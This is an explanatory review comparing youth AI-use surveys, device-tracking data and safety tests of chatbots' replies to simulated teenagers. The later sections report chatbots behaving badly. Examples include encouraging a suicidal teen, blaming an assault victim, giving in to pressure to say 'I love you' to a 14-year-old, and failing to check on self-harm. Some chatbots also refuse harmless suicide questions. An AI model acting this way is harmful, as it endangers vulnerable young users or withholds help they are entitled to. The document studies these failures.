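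A single yes/no question cannot show what a parent said. A parent who only said "Don't tell it your name" and one who spent an hour with their child comparing a chatbot's answers with a textbook would both count as having talked about safety. Some children also answered while the parent who had signed them up was nearby, which may have made it easier to say yes.

### What schools have told children

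Schools have told more children which uses of AI are allowed than how to use it safely or judge its accuracy. In the census, 73% of children said their school or a teacher had told them during the current school year which uses of AI were acceptable in schoolwork. Fewer had heard about using AI safely (56%) or how to tell whether its information is accurate (51%).

| Subject | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | All |
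|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for schoolwork | 61% | 86% | 78% | 73% |
| Using AI safely | 48% | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| Judging accuracy | 42% | 58% | 58% | 51% |

Younger children hear less about all three subjects, although 81% of them use AI. Common Sense Media found no significant differences between public schools and other schools.

In the census, 44% of children have not heard about AI safety from a parent, and 44% have not heard about it from their school. The report does not give the overlap between the two groups, so the share who have heard from neither could be anywhere from zero to 44%. Readers could therefore misunderstand a heading in the report, that more than four in ten children "are not having AI safety conversations with parents or teachers", as meaning that 44% have heard from neither.

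### Why the second survey has much lower figures

About six weeks after the census, NORC also asked about lessons on AI and got far lower percentages. Only 44% of teens said a teacher had ever discussed when they should and should not use AI for schoolwork, 30% had discussed using AI safely, and 26% had discussed how to tell whether its information is accurate.

The fair comparison is with the teens in the census, since NORC did not question younger children. Combining the census's two older age groups gives these figures:

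| Subject | Census, ages 13–17 | NORC, ages 13–17 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for schoolwork | about 83% | 44% | 39 points |
| Using AI safely | about 62% | 30% | 32 points |
| Judging accuracy | about 58% | 26% | 32 points |

Neither chance nor timing can explain differences this large. NORC asked later in the school year and covered any time in the past, while SSRS asked only about the current year. Both should have made NORC's figures higher.

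The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. NORC drew 682 of its teens from a probability panel and added 335 from Prodege, a company whose panel members sign themselves up. The combined sample, after weighting, has a margin of error of ±4.3 points. Even if the teens from the probability panel had matched the census on rules and none of the Prodege teens had heard anything, the unweighted result would have been about 56%, well above 44%.

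The wording probably explains more. SSRS asked whether "your school or a teacher" had communicated about a subject, which covers an email home, an assembly, a line in the school handbook or a note on an assignment. NORC asked what "a teacher" had "discussed in class". A school can send every family its AI policy without any teacher discussing it in class.

NORC's results support this explanation. When it asked teens about their school's rules, 33% said AI was allowed and they understood the rules, and 23% said it was banned. So 56% reported a clear rule, but only 44% said a teacher had discussed when to use AI. At least 12% of teens must have learned the rule some other way, or had that discussion and not ticked the box for it.

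### Separate questions and a single list

SSRS had children answer yes or no for each subject, while NORC showed teens a list of six subjects and told them to select all that applied. A teen could easily leave a box unticked in NORC's format. Survey researchers have known for decades that people say yes to more things when they must answer each one separately.

*Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) combined earlier experiments and found that separate yes/no questions raised the share choosing an item by a factor of 1.42 compared with check-all lists. Multiplying NORC's figures by 1.42 gives about 62% for rules, 43% for safety and 37% for accuracy. On that estimate, the format accounts for a third to a half of the difference from the census, and the rest must have another cause, possibly the wording.

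The factor varies widely between experiments, however. Pew Research Center asked 4,581 adults about bad experiences, such as losing a job or being overcharged for a repair, and randomly assigned them to one format or the other. Figures from the yes/no format were eight points higher on average, and 16 points higher for being overcharged. *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (Kaplan, Yu and Williams, 2025) found average increases of 3 to 15 points, depending on the subject, in an experiment with 1,008 adults.

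The experiment with people closest in age to NORC's teens found a smaller effect. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes a 1994 study by Rasinski and colleagues, who gave 2,210 American high school students 36 items about their experiences at school. Students chose an average of 4.04 items from the select-all lists and 4.6 in the yes/no format, an increase of 14%. An increase of that size would raise NORC's figure for rules from 44% to only about 50%. The article also reports two newer experiments, with about 200 and 260 adults, and neither found a significant difference.

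List length may also matter. In one of the five web experiments in Thomas and Klein's *Merely Incidental?*, people ticked fewer of the same five products when the list also contained others. The number of products made no significant difference when people answered yes or no to each. NORC's list was twice as long as the set of questions in the census, though both were short.

Researchers disagree about which format is more accurate. People may skim a list and tick too few boxes, which makes the figures too low, or tend to agree when asked separate questions, which makes them too high. Pew favours separate questions because few people would falsely claim to have lost a home or been treated for addiction, so the higher figures in its experiment were probably more accurate. That reasoning is weaker for lessons on AI, because a teen has no reason to be embarrassed about having had one and may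 say yes from a vague memory.

The ranking of the answers is more reliable than the exact percentages. Callegaro and colleagues found that items ranked in the same order in both formats, and Pew found almost the same. In both the census and the NORC survey, rules rank well ahead of safety, and safety slightly ahead of accuracy. Schools have probably told most teens something about the rules, but many teens do not remember a teacher discussing AI in class.

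Common Sense Media published both surveys within ten weeks of each other, but the second report does not mention the higher school figures in the first. Both reports also include a 73% figure, and the two are easy to confuse. The census figure is the share of children who had heard from their school about the rules, while the NORC figure is the share of teens who had never discussed with a teacher what AI is and how it works.

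Teens may hear about the rules without understanding or following them. In the NORC survey, 35% did not know or understand their school's rules, and 28% said the rules varied a lot between teachers. Of those who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of that group had switched to a personal device.

### Two measures of turning to AI for schoolwork

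NORC's figure for AI use in schoolwork is also lower, at 70% of teens compared with about 83% of all teens based on the census figures. NORC defined an AI tool as a website or app that simulates human intelligence, and a teen could easily think that excludes search summaries. The census specifically listed search summaries, and it counted even teens who used AI for schoolwork less than once a month.

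The surveys seem further apart on where teens turn first. In the census, about 30% of teens would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. In the NORC survey, only 10% said that using an AI app or tool was the first thing they usually did when stuck. But SSRS asked whom children would "ask or chat with", so it did not offer working alone or searching online as answers. NORC offered both:

| First thing teens usually do when stuck | Share |
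|---|---|
| Ask a teacher or parent | 26% |
| Try to work it out alone | 25% |
| Ask a friend | 14% |
| Search online with an AI summary available | 12% |
| Search online without an AI summary | 10% |
| Use an AI app or tool | 10% |

Among the teens who chose an adult, a friend or an AI tool, 20% chose the AI tool (10 out of 50). If searches with an AI summary also count as turning to AI, the share is 35% (22 out of 62). The census figure of 30% lies between these figures, so the surveys are compatible. When teens must choose whom or what to ask, roughly a quarter to a third choose AI, but many prefer to try the problem themselves first.

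## How other surveys and device records compare

About 73% of teens in the census had used a chatbot by March 2026. A Pew Research Center survey conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025 found that 64% of teens the same age, 13 to 17, had done so. Pew questioned 1,458 teens, according to The Star's *Survey* (2025), at least twice as many as the census did. Chance and six months of growth could easily account for the nine-point difference, so the two results are consistent.

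Their figures for daily use are also close. About three in ten of Pew's teens used chatbots daily, and 29% of teens in the census used AI of any kind daily. The census figure should be higher, since it also covers search summaries, image tools and writing assistants. Teens probably thought mainly of chatbots when SSRS asked how often they use AI, and forgot the summaries they scroll past. If so, most of the census's daily AI users use chatbots daily.

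Pew also asked parents, and only about half said their teen uses chatbots. Surveys that rely on parents are therefore likely to underestimate use, which is a good reason to ask children directly, as the census did.

The surveys differ much more on what teens use AI for. The table gives shares of all teens aged 13 to 17, including those who never use AI.

| Purpose | Pew, chatbots only | Census, any AI |
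|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | about 83% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | about 78% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew); feelings or personal problems (census) | 12% | about 38% |

The 70% that Common Sense Media reported for schoolwork from its NORC survey falls between the two. In Pew's survey, 10% of teens said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% said some and 23% said a little. Most teens who use chatbots for schoolwork use them for only part of it.

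### Emotional support: 12% or 38%

In the census, 38% of all teens have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, including about 35% of all 13- to 15-year-olds and 44% of all 16- to 17-year-olds. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is 12%. The 26-point gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

Growth in use between the two surveys explains little of the difference. RAND, a research organisation, reported that the share of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose by nearly half in a year. At that rate, Pew's 12% would have reached only 14% or 15% by the time of the census.

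The census's broader definition of AI could explain a little more. About 17% of teens have used some kind of AI but never a chatbot. If they had discussed their feelings with AI as often as other teen AI users, they would account for about seven of the 38 points. The true number must be lower, because search summaries and tools like Grammarly allow little conversation. Pew's definition was broader in one respect, because it gave Character.ai, a companion service, as an example of a chatbot, while the census list included no companions.

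At least 16 points remain, and they must come mostly from how the two organisations asked the question. Pew reported whether teens had used chatbots for support, yes or no. SSRS asked "How often do you use AI for...?" and offered eight frequencies, from "almost constantly" to less than once a month, along with "never". A teen who once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend might say no to Pew but choose less than once a month on the SSRS scale. Of the AI users of all ages who had discussed their feelings with AI, 38% did so less than once a month. If the same is true of teens, leaving out these occasional users would reduce the census figure from 38% to about 24%. Counting only those who do it every week would reduce it to about 13%, almost the same as Pew's figure.

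The wording probably explains much of the rest, since a teen who asks for help with a trivial personal problem may not think of it as emotional support. But wording cannot be the only reason the surveys disagree, because Pew's "for fun or entertainment" and the census's "entertainment or just for fun" mean the same thing, yet the figures are 31 points apart. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the wording, a survey company would have to assign the versions at random to similar groups of teens.

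Until someone does that, both figures can be used if they are described correctly. In autumn 2025, about one in eight teens said they had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. By spring 2026, nearly two in five had at some point raised a feeling or a personal problem with some kind of AI.

### Asking for help when sad or stressed

McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 young people in November 2025. They found that 19.2% said they had sought a chatbot's advice when sad or stressed, close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a mental health professional. The 19.2% is higher than Pew's figure mainly because McBain's survey included young adults, who use chatbots this way more often. The odds of having sought such advice were more than three times as high for people aged 18 to 21 as for 12- to 14-year-olds, after adjustment for other characteristics.

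The published summary has no separate percentage for minors, but the previous year's survey allows an estimate. HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) reports 13.1% overall and 22.2% at ages 18 to 21 for that survey, which implies about 7% at ages 12 to 17. If the age pattern stayed the same, the figure for minors in November 2025 was about 10%, close to Pew's 12%.

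The share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in the earlier survey to 19.2% in the later one, but the increase came from occasional users. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of those who sought advice did so at least monthly, or 8.6% of all the young people surveyed. In the later one, 42.8% did, or 8.2% of everyone surveyed. The question may also have become broader. HealthDay's summary of the earlier survey mentions feeling sad, angry or nervous, while the later survey added stress, which is common among students.

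Another survey from autumn 2025, by the research company Surgo Health, also produced a low figure. The company interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by telephone. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that 12% used AI primarily for mental health support.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds who had used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Since 56% of British children that age had used AI, this is about 6% of all children in the age group. Ofcom's full report, *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), gives the 11% as a share of AI users, but its news summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives it as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds.

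*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 2,850 teens aged 13 to 17 in the United States, France and Brazil in November and December 2025, and included only those who had already used a chatbot. In the United States, 31% said they used chatbots often or almost always to express thoughts and feelings, compared with 34% in Brazil and 14% in France. Daily use was 36% in the United States, 46% in Brazil and about 20% in France.

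If 31% of American teens who use chatbots frequently express their thoughts and feelings to one, that is about 20% of all American teens, a larger share than Pew found had ever sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The question's wording is a likelier reason for the difference than heavy use in the Boston sample, since "express thoughts and feelings" could include giving an opinion on a film. Nearly half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey used one daily, compared with 36% in the Boston survey.

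The wording of the question also seems to affect whether boys or girls report more use. McBain and colleagues asked about distress and found that females had about twice the odds of males of having sought advice. Bickham and colleagues asked about expressing thoughts and feelings in general and found that American boys did so more than girls. The census, whose question covered both feelings and problems, found no significant difference.

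### The Jed Foundation's school survey

The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. When it first described the data in a July 2026 press release, it said that four in five had used some type of AI (The Jed Foundation (2026)). In October 2026, the public radio network NPR reported that 90% had used a chatbot, in an article republished by KJZZ. Chatbot users cannot outnumber AI users, so the foundation must have changed how it counted or which students it counted between the two announcements.

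This sample is much larger than the census's but no better for estimating national use, because the students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own programmes. Schools that sign up for help with mental health and suicide prevention may differ from other schools in their students' problems, their staff or how openly students talk about distress. The 90% therefore does not show that the census's 67% for chatbots is too low, especially as the census includes younger children.

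The July release also reported that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. That figure could include students who used AI at those times without talking to it about their feelings. For example, McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts interviewed by NPR, has a chatbot put her tasks in order when they overwhelm her. Nearly a third of the students surveyed had asked AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship.

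Middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, although they used AI less overall. In the census, discussing feelings with AI became more common with age. Both results can be true if younger students turn to AI when they are upset but are less likely to tell it why.

The foundation's most important finding is that students who used AI for emotional support, companionship or advice on problems, or when they felt bad, tended to have poorer mental health, were lonelier, and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The census similarly found that lonely AI users were more likely to discuss their feelings with AI, but the foundation's finding extends to more serious problems. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or students already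 in distress turn to AI. The link with past suicidal behaviour gives some support to the second explanation, because some of those episodes probably happened before the student first used a chatbot.

The results of all these surveys vary enormously with what each one counted:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK AI users, 8–17 | Using AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
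| Pew Research Center | US teens, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| MindSite News, on Surgo Health | Ages 13–24 | Using AI primarily for mental health support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, ages 12–21 | Advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Bickham and colleagues | US chatbot users, 13–17 | Often expressing thoughts and feelings to a chatbot | 31% |
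| Common Sense Media, census | US teens, 13–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | about 38% |
| The Jed Foundation | Students in its partner schools | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | nearly 60% |

The figures are lowest when the question is about using AI for support or friendship, and highest when it is only about whether a feeling was present or came up. The census figure is near the upper end, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many teens rely on AI for emotional support.

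### Children below the minimum age

Common Sense Media published a second survey under the census name on 27 October 2026, which is easy to confuse with the June census. It covered how 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 spend their free time with television, video, games, social media and, for the first time, AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). It found that 65% had used AI tools such as chatbots and companions in their free time, close to the 67% in the June census who had ever used a chatbot.

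| Age | June census: ever used a chatbot | October media census: used AI in free time |
|---|---|---|
| Tweens, 9–12 | 58% | nearly half |
| Teens, 13–17 | about 73% | 77% |
| All | 67% | 65% |

The totals agree, but the figure for tweens is about nine points lower in October. This could reflect the October question, which left out children who use chatbots only for school, rather than a drop in use. That would explain the whole gap if about one in six of the tweens who have used a chatbot used them only for school, which is plausible because almost half of AI users that age use AI on a school device. Chance may also have contributed, since two surveys with samples of this size could easily differ by seven or eight points for tweens even if nothing had changed. Between half and three-fifths of tweens have probably used a chatbot.

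Unlike the June census, the October survey also reports weekly use excluding search summaries. By that measure, 47% of teens and 26% of tweens use AI in their free time at least once a week. In June, about 58% of teens and 44% of tweens used AI of any kind that often. The difference between the two surveys is much larger for tweens, so among weekly AI users in the June census, tweens are less likely than teens to use a chatbot weekly.

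The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used one. Supreet Mann, who directs research at Common Sense Media, concludes that age limits do not appear to be working. The pattern by age supports her. If the limits kept most younger children out, use should jump at 13, but it rises about as much from 9 to 11 (19 points) as from 11 to 13 (18 points). However, each age group had only about 135 children, so each percentage could be off by about ten points.

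The figures do not show how children get around the age limit, or whether they need to. A 9-year-old can open ChatGPT without an account, use a parent's account or ask a question with a parent beside them, and all three count as having used a chatbot. Children ignore age limits on other services too. In Ofcom's research, 90% of British children aged 8 to 12 said they used at least one online service with a minimum age of 13 or higher, most often YouTube.

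### Widely used but seldom loved

In the October survey, only 11% of the teens and 15% of the tweens who use AI in their free time said they enjoy it "a lot", or about 8% of all teens and 7% of all tweens. AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen activity in the survey. When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the children chose ChatGPT, while 66% of tweens and 32% of teens chose YouTube.

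These answers are a useful check on the June finding that 89% of AI users use it "for entertainment or just for fun", because a child who made one silly picture would count towards the 89% but might not enjoy AI a lot. The answers also make widespread dependence on AI look less likely. However, each child could choose only one platform, and someone who needs a chatbot for homework might still prefer to keep YouTube.

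Mann suggests that children may treat AI as a tool they use without loving, like a word processor, or that teens may have mixed feelings about their use and so not rate it as a good experience. The first explanation fits teens well, since schoolwork is their most common use of AI, but it fits tweens less well, because in June more of them used AI for fun than for schoolwork.

### What devices record

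All the figures so far depend on what children remember and are willing to say, but Ofcom has also recorded what children do on their devices. For its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), parents of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 let a company install tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers their children used. The software logged every website and app for 28 consecutive days between October 2025 and early March 2026.

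In that time, 55% of the children visited a standalone AI service, meaning one with its own website or app. ChatGPT was the most visited, at 33%, and no other service exceeded 7%.

| Age | Any standalone AI service | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 40% | 16% |
| 10–12 | 54% | 35% |
| 13–14 | 72% | 48% |
| 15–17 | not published | 60% |

The figure for ages 15 to 17 comes from a separate tracking panel run by the research firm Ipsos and covers November 2025.

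The logs do not cover devices that children use only at school, which matters because 44% of AI users in the American census use a school device. The software could not track Chromebooks, which 98 of the children used, or Amazon Fire tablets, which 56 used. Four in five children had only one device tracked. The software recorded visits to AI websites in a browser, but it could not detect AI inside other services, such as Google's search summaries or Snapchat's My AI. Some children may also have behaved differently because they knew about the tracking.

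In other ways, the logs overstate use. They count any visit longer than one second, including accidental taps and visits that never got past the log-in page. The least active quarter of ChatGPT's visitors spent less than a minute on it all month. Without them, the share of children using ChatGPT would fall from 33% to about 25%.

Nothing in the logs suggests that children exaggerate whether they use AI. In Ofcom's survey, 56% of British children aged 8 to 17 said they had ever used it. In the logs, 55% of those aged 8 to 14 visited an AI service in a single month, and 60% of those aged 15 to 17 visited ChatGPT alone. If anything, the survey figure looks slightly low, perhaps because some children don't know that an app they use is AI and others prefer not to admit using it. In another British survey, *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026), 53% of young people were worried that their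 school might wrongly think they had used AI for their work.

Children report spending more time on AI than device records show. In the October survey, American children who had used AI the day before reported spending about an hour on it. British children who visited ChatGPT spent an average of one hour and three minutes on it over 28 days, spread across 45 visits. The most active quarter averaged about eight minutes a day. Part of the difference arises because frequent users are more likely than occasional ones to have used AI the day before a survey, and because the American figure covers teens up to 17 and every chatbot. But British 15- to 17-year-olds who visited ChatGPT spent only two hours and 18 minutes on it in a month, so an hour a day is probably too high for a typical user.

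British children also spend very little of their time online on ChatGPT. The average across all the children in the study, including those who never opened it, is about 21 minutes a month out of roughly 100 hours online, compared with 49 minutes a day on YouTube.

Few children in the logs used companion apps, but some of those who did used them heavily. About 2% of the children visited PolyBuzz, and about 2% visited Character AI. Both apps let users chat with invented characters. One 13-year-old girl opened PolyBuzz 32 times in one day and spent an hour and 38 minutes on it that day. She used it on 24 of the 28 days, for a total of nearly 12 hours. Since 2% of the sample is about 14 children, she may account for a third or more of the PolyBuzz time the study recorded.

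These shares are small compared with those in an earlier Common Sense Media survey of American teens aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The 72% is higher than Pew's figure for chatbots of every kind, so many of those teens must have counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions. The logs record which app a child opened, but not whether the child asked ChatGPT about fractions or treated it as a friend.

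Records like Ofcom's are scarce, partly because they are hard to collect. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* used data from the ABCD study, a large American study of child development. Of 4,754 participants at one follow-up, 1,483 agreed to install a logging app, but the researchers obtained logs for only 495. All 495 used Android phones, because Apple blocked such apps at the time. The analysis covered total screen time, social media and games, but not AI. Apple still restricts access to detailed records, so researchers often have to ask iPhone users for screenshots of their screen-time summaries, as *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* explains.

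The census's figure of 24% for daily use therefore remains unchecked. An average of 45 visits a month could mean that most ChatGPT users open it daily or that a few open it very often. Ofcom reports that children used Character AI on an average of 16 days in the month, but it gives no such figure for ChatGPT. If Ofcom published that figure and the share of children who opened ChatGPT on most days, researchers could compare them with children's own answers about daily use.

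## Tests of the answers chatbots give young people

Surveys and device records show that children ask chatbots personal questions, but not how good the answers are. To find out, researchers write messages as a young person might, send them to several chatbots and grade the replies for accuracy, safety and whether they direct the child to help. In smaller studies, the graders are usually doctors who don't know which chatbot wrote each reply. The largest studies use another AI model as the grader because there are too many conversations for people to read.

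### Simulated emergencies

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, ten of them general assistants and 15 AI companions. One researcher played a teenager in three emergencies adapted from medical training cases: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations.

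| Grade | General chatbots (30 conversations) | AI companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Top mark for being understandable | 97% | 71% |
| Top mark for empathy | 93% | 42% |
| Top mark for appropriate advice | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |

General chatbots did fairly well, but they gave no specific referral in about a quarter of the emergencies. Their results come from only 30 conversations, so their true referral rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The gap between them and the companions is far too large to be due to chance.

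Percentages like these can hide the worst replies, because the table counts such replies the same as those that were merely unhelpful. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that one chatbot told the suicidal teenager to go ahead, and that another reply suggested the assault victim had attracted the attention.

Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 had any standard age check, and entering a date of birth counted as one. Ofcom's device records suggest that few younger children use dedicated companion apps, so the poor results probably apply to a small group.

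### When the conversation goes on

A teenager in trouble may not describe the problem in the first message and may refuse the first offer of help. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle such conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teens aged 13 to 17, and an AI model played the teen in casual text messages for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teen. They ran the resulting 983 versions on 18 AI models, once with no added instructions and once with instructions that identified the user as a teen and explained how to respond safely.

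Another model graded the 32,555 resulting conversations on 22 criteria. Without the instructions, the models failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. With them, they failed 24.9%. Adding up the published counts gives these rates for some of the models:

| Model | Failed without teen instructions | Failed with teen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 24% | 17% |
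| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 31% | 16% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 52% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 61% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 61% | 44% |

A model was counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions, so the share of conversations that went wrong is lower than 43.3%. A model that failed 6% of versions at random would fail at least one of nine about 43% of the time (1 − 0.94⁹). Real failures cluster because the versions share an opening, so the rate per conversation is higher than 6%. Where the chatbot had offered outside help, the failure rate was 20% to 24% without the instructions and about 13% with them.

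The failures also differ in seriousness. The criteria cover both helping someone plan a suicide attempt and telling a teenager that they probably have a particular illness. Even with the instructions, the models failed the criterion on mental health diagnosis in 60% of the scenarios where it applied. Some parents would find a tentative "it sounds like depression" less alarming than the word "failure" would suggest.

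Models failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant scenarios, and telling them the user was a teen made no difference. When a user had recently self-harmed, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent in close to 75% of scenarios. The instructions reduced failures on emotional dependence much more, from 54% to 15%. Most of that improvement was partial, though, and models fully met the criterion in only about 18% of scenarios.

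When the simulated teen pushed back against a limit, failure rates rose by about 12 percentage points on both mental health diagnosis and help with substance misuse, and by about 10 on medication advice. In one conversation, a 14-year-old asked a chatbot to say it loved them. The chatbot refused twice, then agreed to pretend, and eventually said it without qualification, a failure that a test grading only the first reply would have missed.

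Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the models generate before they reply. Sometimes this reasoning described the danger but ended in a decision to skip a necessary step, almost always because the teen had already refused help. Respecting a refusal is usually polite, but in these cases it can leave the teen with no one to turn to except the chatbot.

The grading is open to question. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was one of the 18 models tested. In a trial of 30 conversations, it agreed with most clinicians on 91% of the judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. The clinicians often disagreed with one another, for example on how much a chatbot should ask about risks the teen had not mentioned.

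### The app and the model behind it

Mock and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Gemini through developer access, a direct connection that programmers use to build a model into their own products, rather than through the apps a child would use. Companies can add filters and instructions to their apps, and these can change the answers considerably.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how chatbots' answers differ between their public websites and developer access. In March 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the public website and 100 times through developer access. Clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. The public versions directly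 answered the most dangerous questions 4.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% through developer access. For questions at the next level down, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

The overall rate of direct answers, 69.8%, is not a failure rate, because a direct answer is sometimes the right one. Someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts should get it, and the study counted a refusal to that question as "indirect". The 4.6% is reassuring but may hide a problem. It represents 138 answers to six questions, which could be spread widely or come mostly from one product that nearly always answers one or two of them.

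ChatGPT and its rivals are probably safer in their own apps than in the tests by Mock and colleagues, at least when someone asks for dangerous information. It is less clear that the apps are better at noticing hints. Children may also encounter these models in other companies' games and learning tools. Cantor and colleagues warn that these products may lack the apps' safeguards.

The same caution applies to KORA, a child-safety test of 32 models. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half the scenarios, but the test leaves out the filters, parental controls and other protections that companies add around their models.

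AI search summaries have received less attention, although more children in the census had seen them than had used a chatbot. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence, and presented forum posts as comparable to medical institutions.

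### Sexual health, growth and diet

Chatbots can be very good at answering plain factual health questions. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections twice, including whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing. Two specialists graded the 180 answers from 1 to 5. The median safety score was 5 for every model, and the median accuracy score was 5 for two models and 4.88 for the third.

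The answers were much too hard to read. Health writers aim for the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old. Two of the models wrote at about the level of the last year of high school, and GPT-5.4 wrote at the level of a university graduate. A 13-year-old could get a correct answer and not understand it. The child could ask for a simpler answer, but the researchers did not try this.

The questions were also tidy, and the researchers left out any that needed a judgement about an individual. Real questions may be harder. An earlier study, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, used 195 questions that people had asked a clinic's phone line in Melbourne. Standard ChatGPT got 64.8% right, and a chatbot adapted for the purpose got 85.2%. Some callers asked about things like opening hours, which a general chatbot could easily get wrong.

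*Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* found that ChatGPT's answers about growth and short stature were mostly reliable and improved with new versions, but its recommendations to see a health professional fell sharply. Better answers may give a worried 12-year-old less reason to see a doctor, even when only an examination can answer the question.

Chatbots did worse when they had to make a plan. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots for meal plans for four imaginary 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The plans averaged about 695 kilocalories a day less than a dietitian's, roughly a full meal, and had too little carbohydrate. Part of the gap arose because the sample request asked for a weight-loss plan, while the dietitian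 did not restrict calories for the two teens who were overweight but not obese. A careful adviser would have questioned the request, and teenagers with eating disorders may ask for the same thing.

Sheen and colleagues also found that chatbots gave advice without asking about the child's circumstances. The researchers posed as ten fictional children, aged 10 or 15, and asked ChatGPT and Claude about eating, weight and looks. The chatbots discouraged crash diets and suggested talking to adults or health professionals, but did not mention particular services, such as Britain's National Health Service.

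### Scripted teenagers and real ones

That study appeared in December 2025, but the conversations took place around New Year 2024, with models that have long since been replaced. The meal plans also came from older models. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), reports that chatbots have since become better at responding to explicit statements about suicide, but now struggle mainly with hints, vague remarks and warning signs spread over several messages. Common Sense Media (2025) found the same weakness in the tests behind its product ratings.

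No study in the review had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Clinicians rated the simulated teen used by Mock and colleagues "very realistic" or "mostly realistic", but no teenagers checked it. Some real conversations also last much longer than twenty exchanges. Zuromski and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot that discussed suicide with him at length and did not encourage him to seek help from his family or a professional.

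Researchers also choose difficult cases because easy ones reveal little. When testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a troubled 13-year-old, 44% of the replies contained harmful content. The testers had often persisted after a refusal. Multiplying such a rate by the number of children who use chatbots would not give the number harmed.

Reports from teenagers suggest that serious failures also happen outside tests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in its survey of nearly 3,500 teens, 47% had experienced a potentially harmful interaction and 13.0% said a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teens reported such experiences more often. The teens' answers depend on how each of them understood the question, and nobody has compared them with the chat records.

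Chatbots can also be too cautious. Some refuse harmless questions about what suicide is, and one study in the review found that only 4% of replies to questions about suicide included evidence-based prevention advice.

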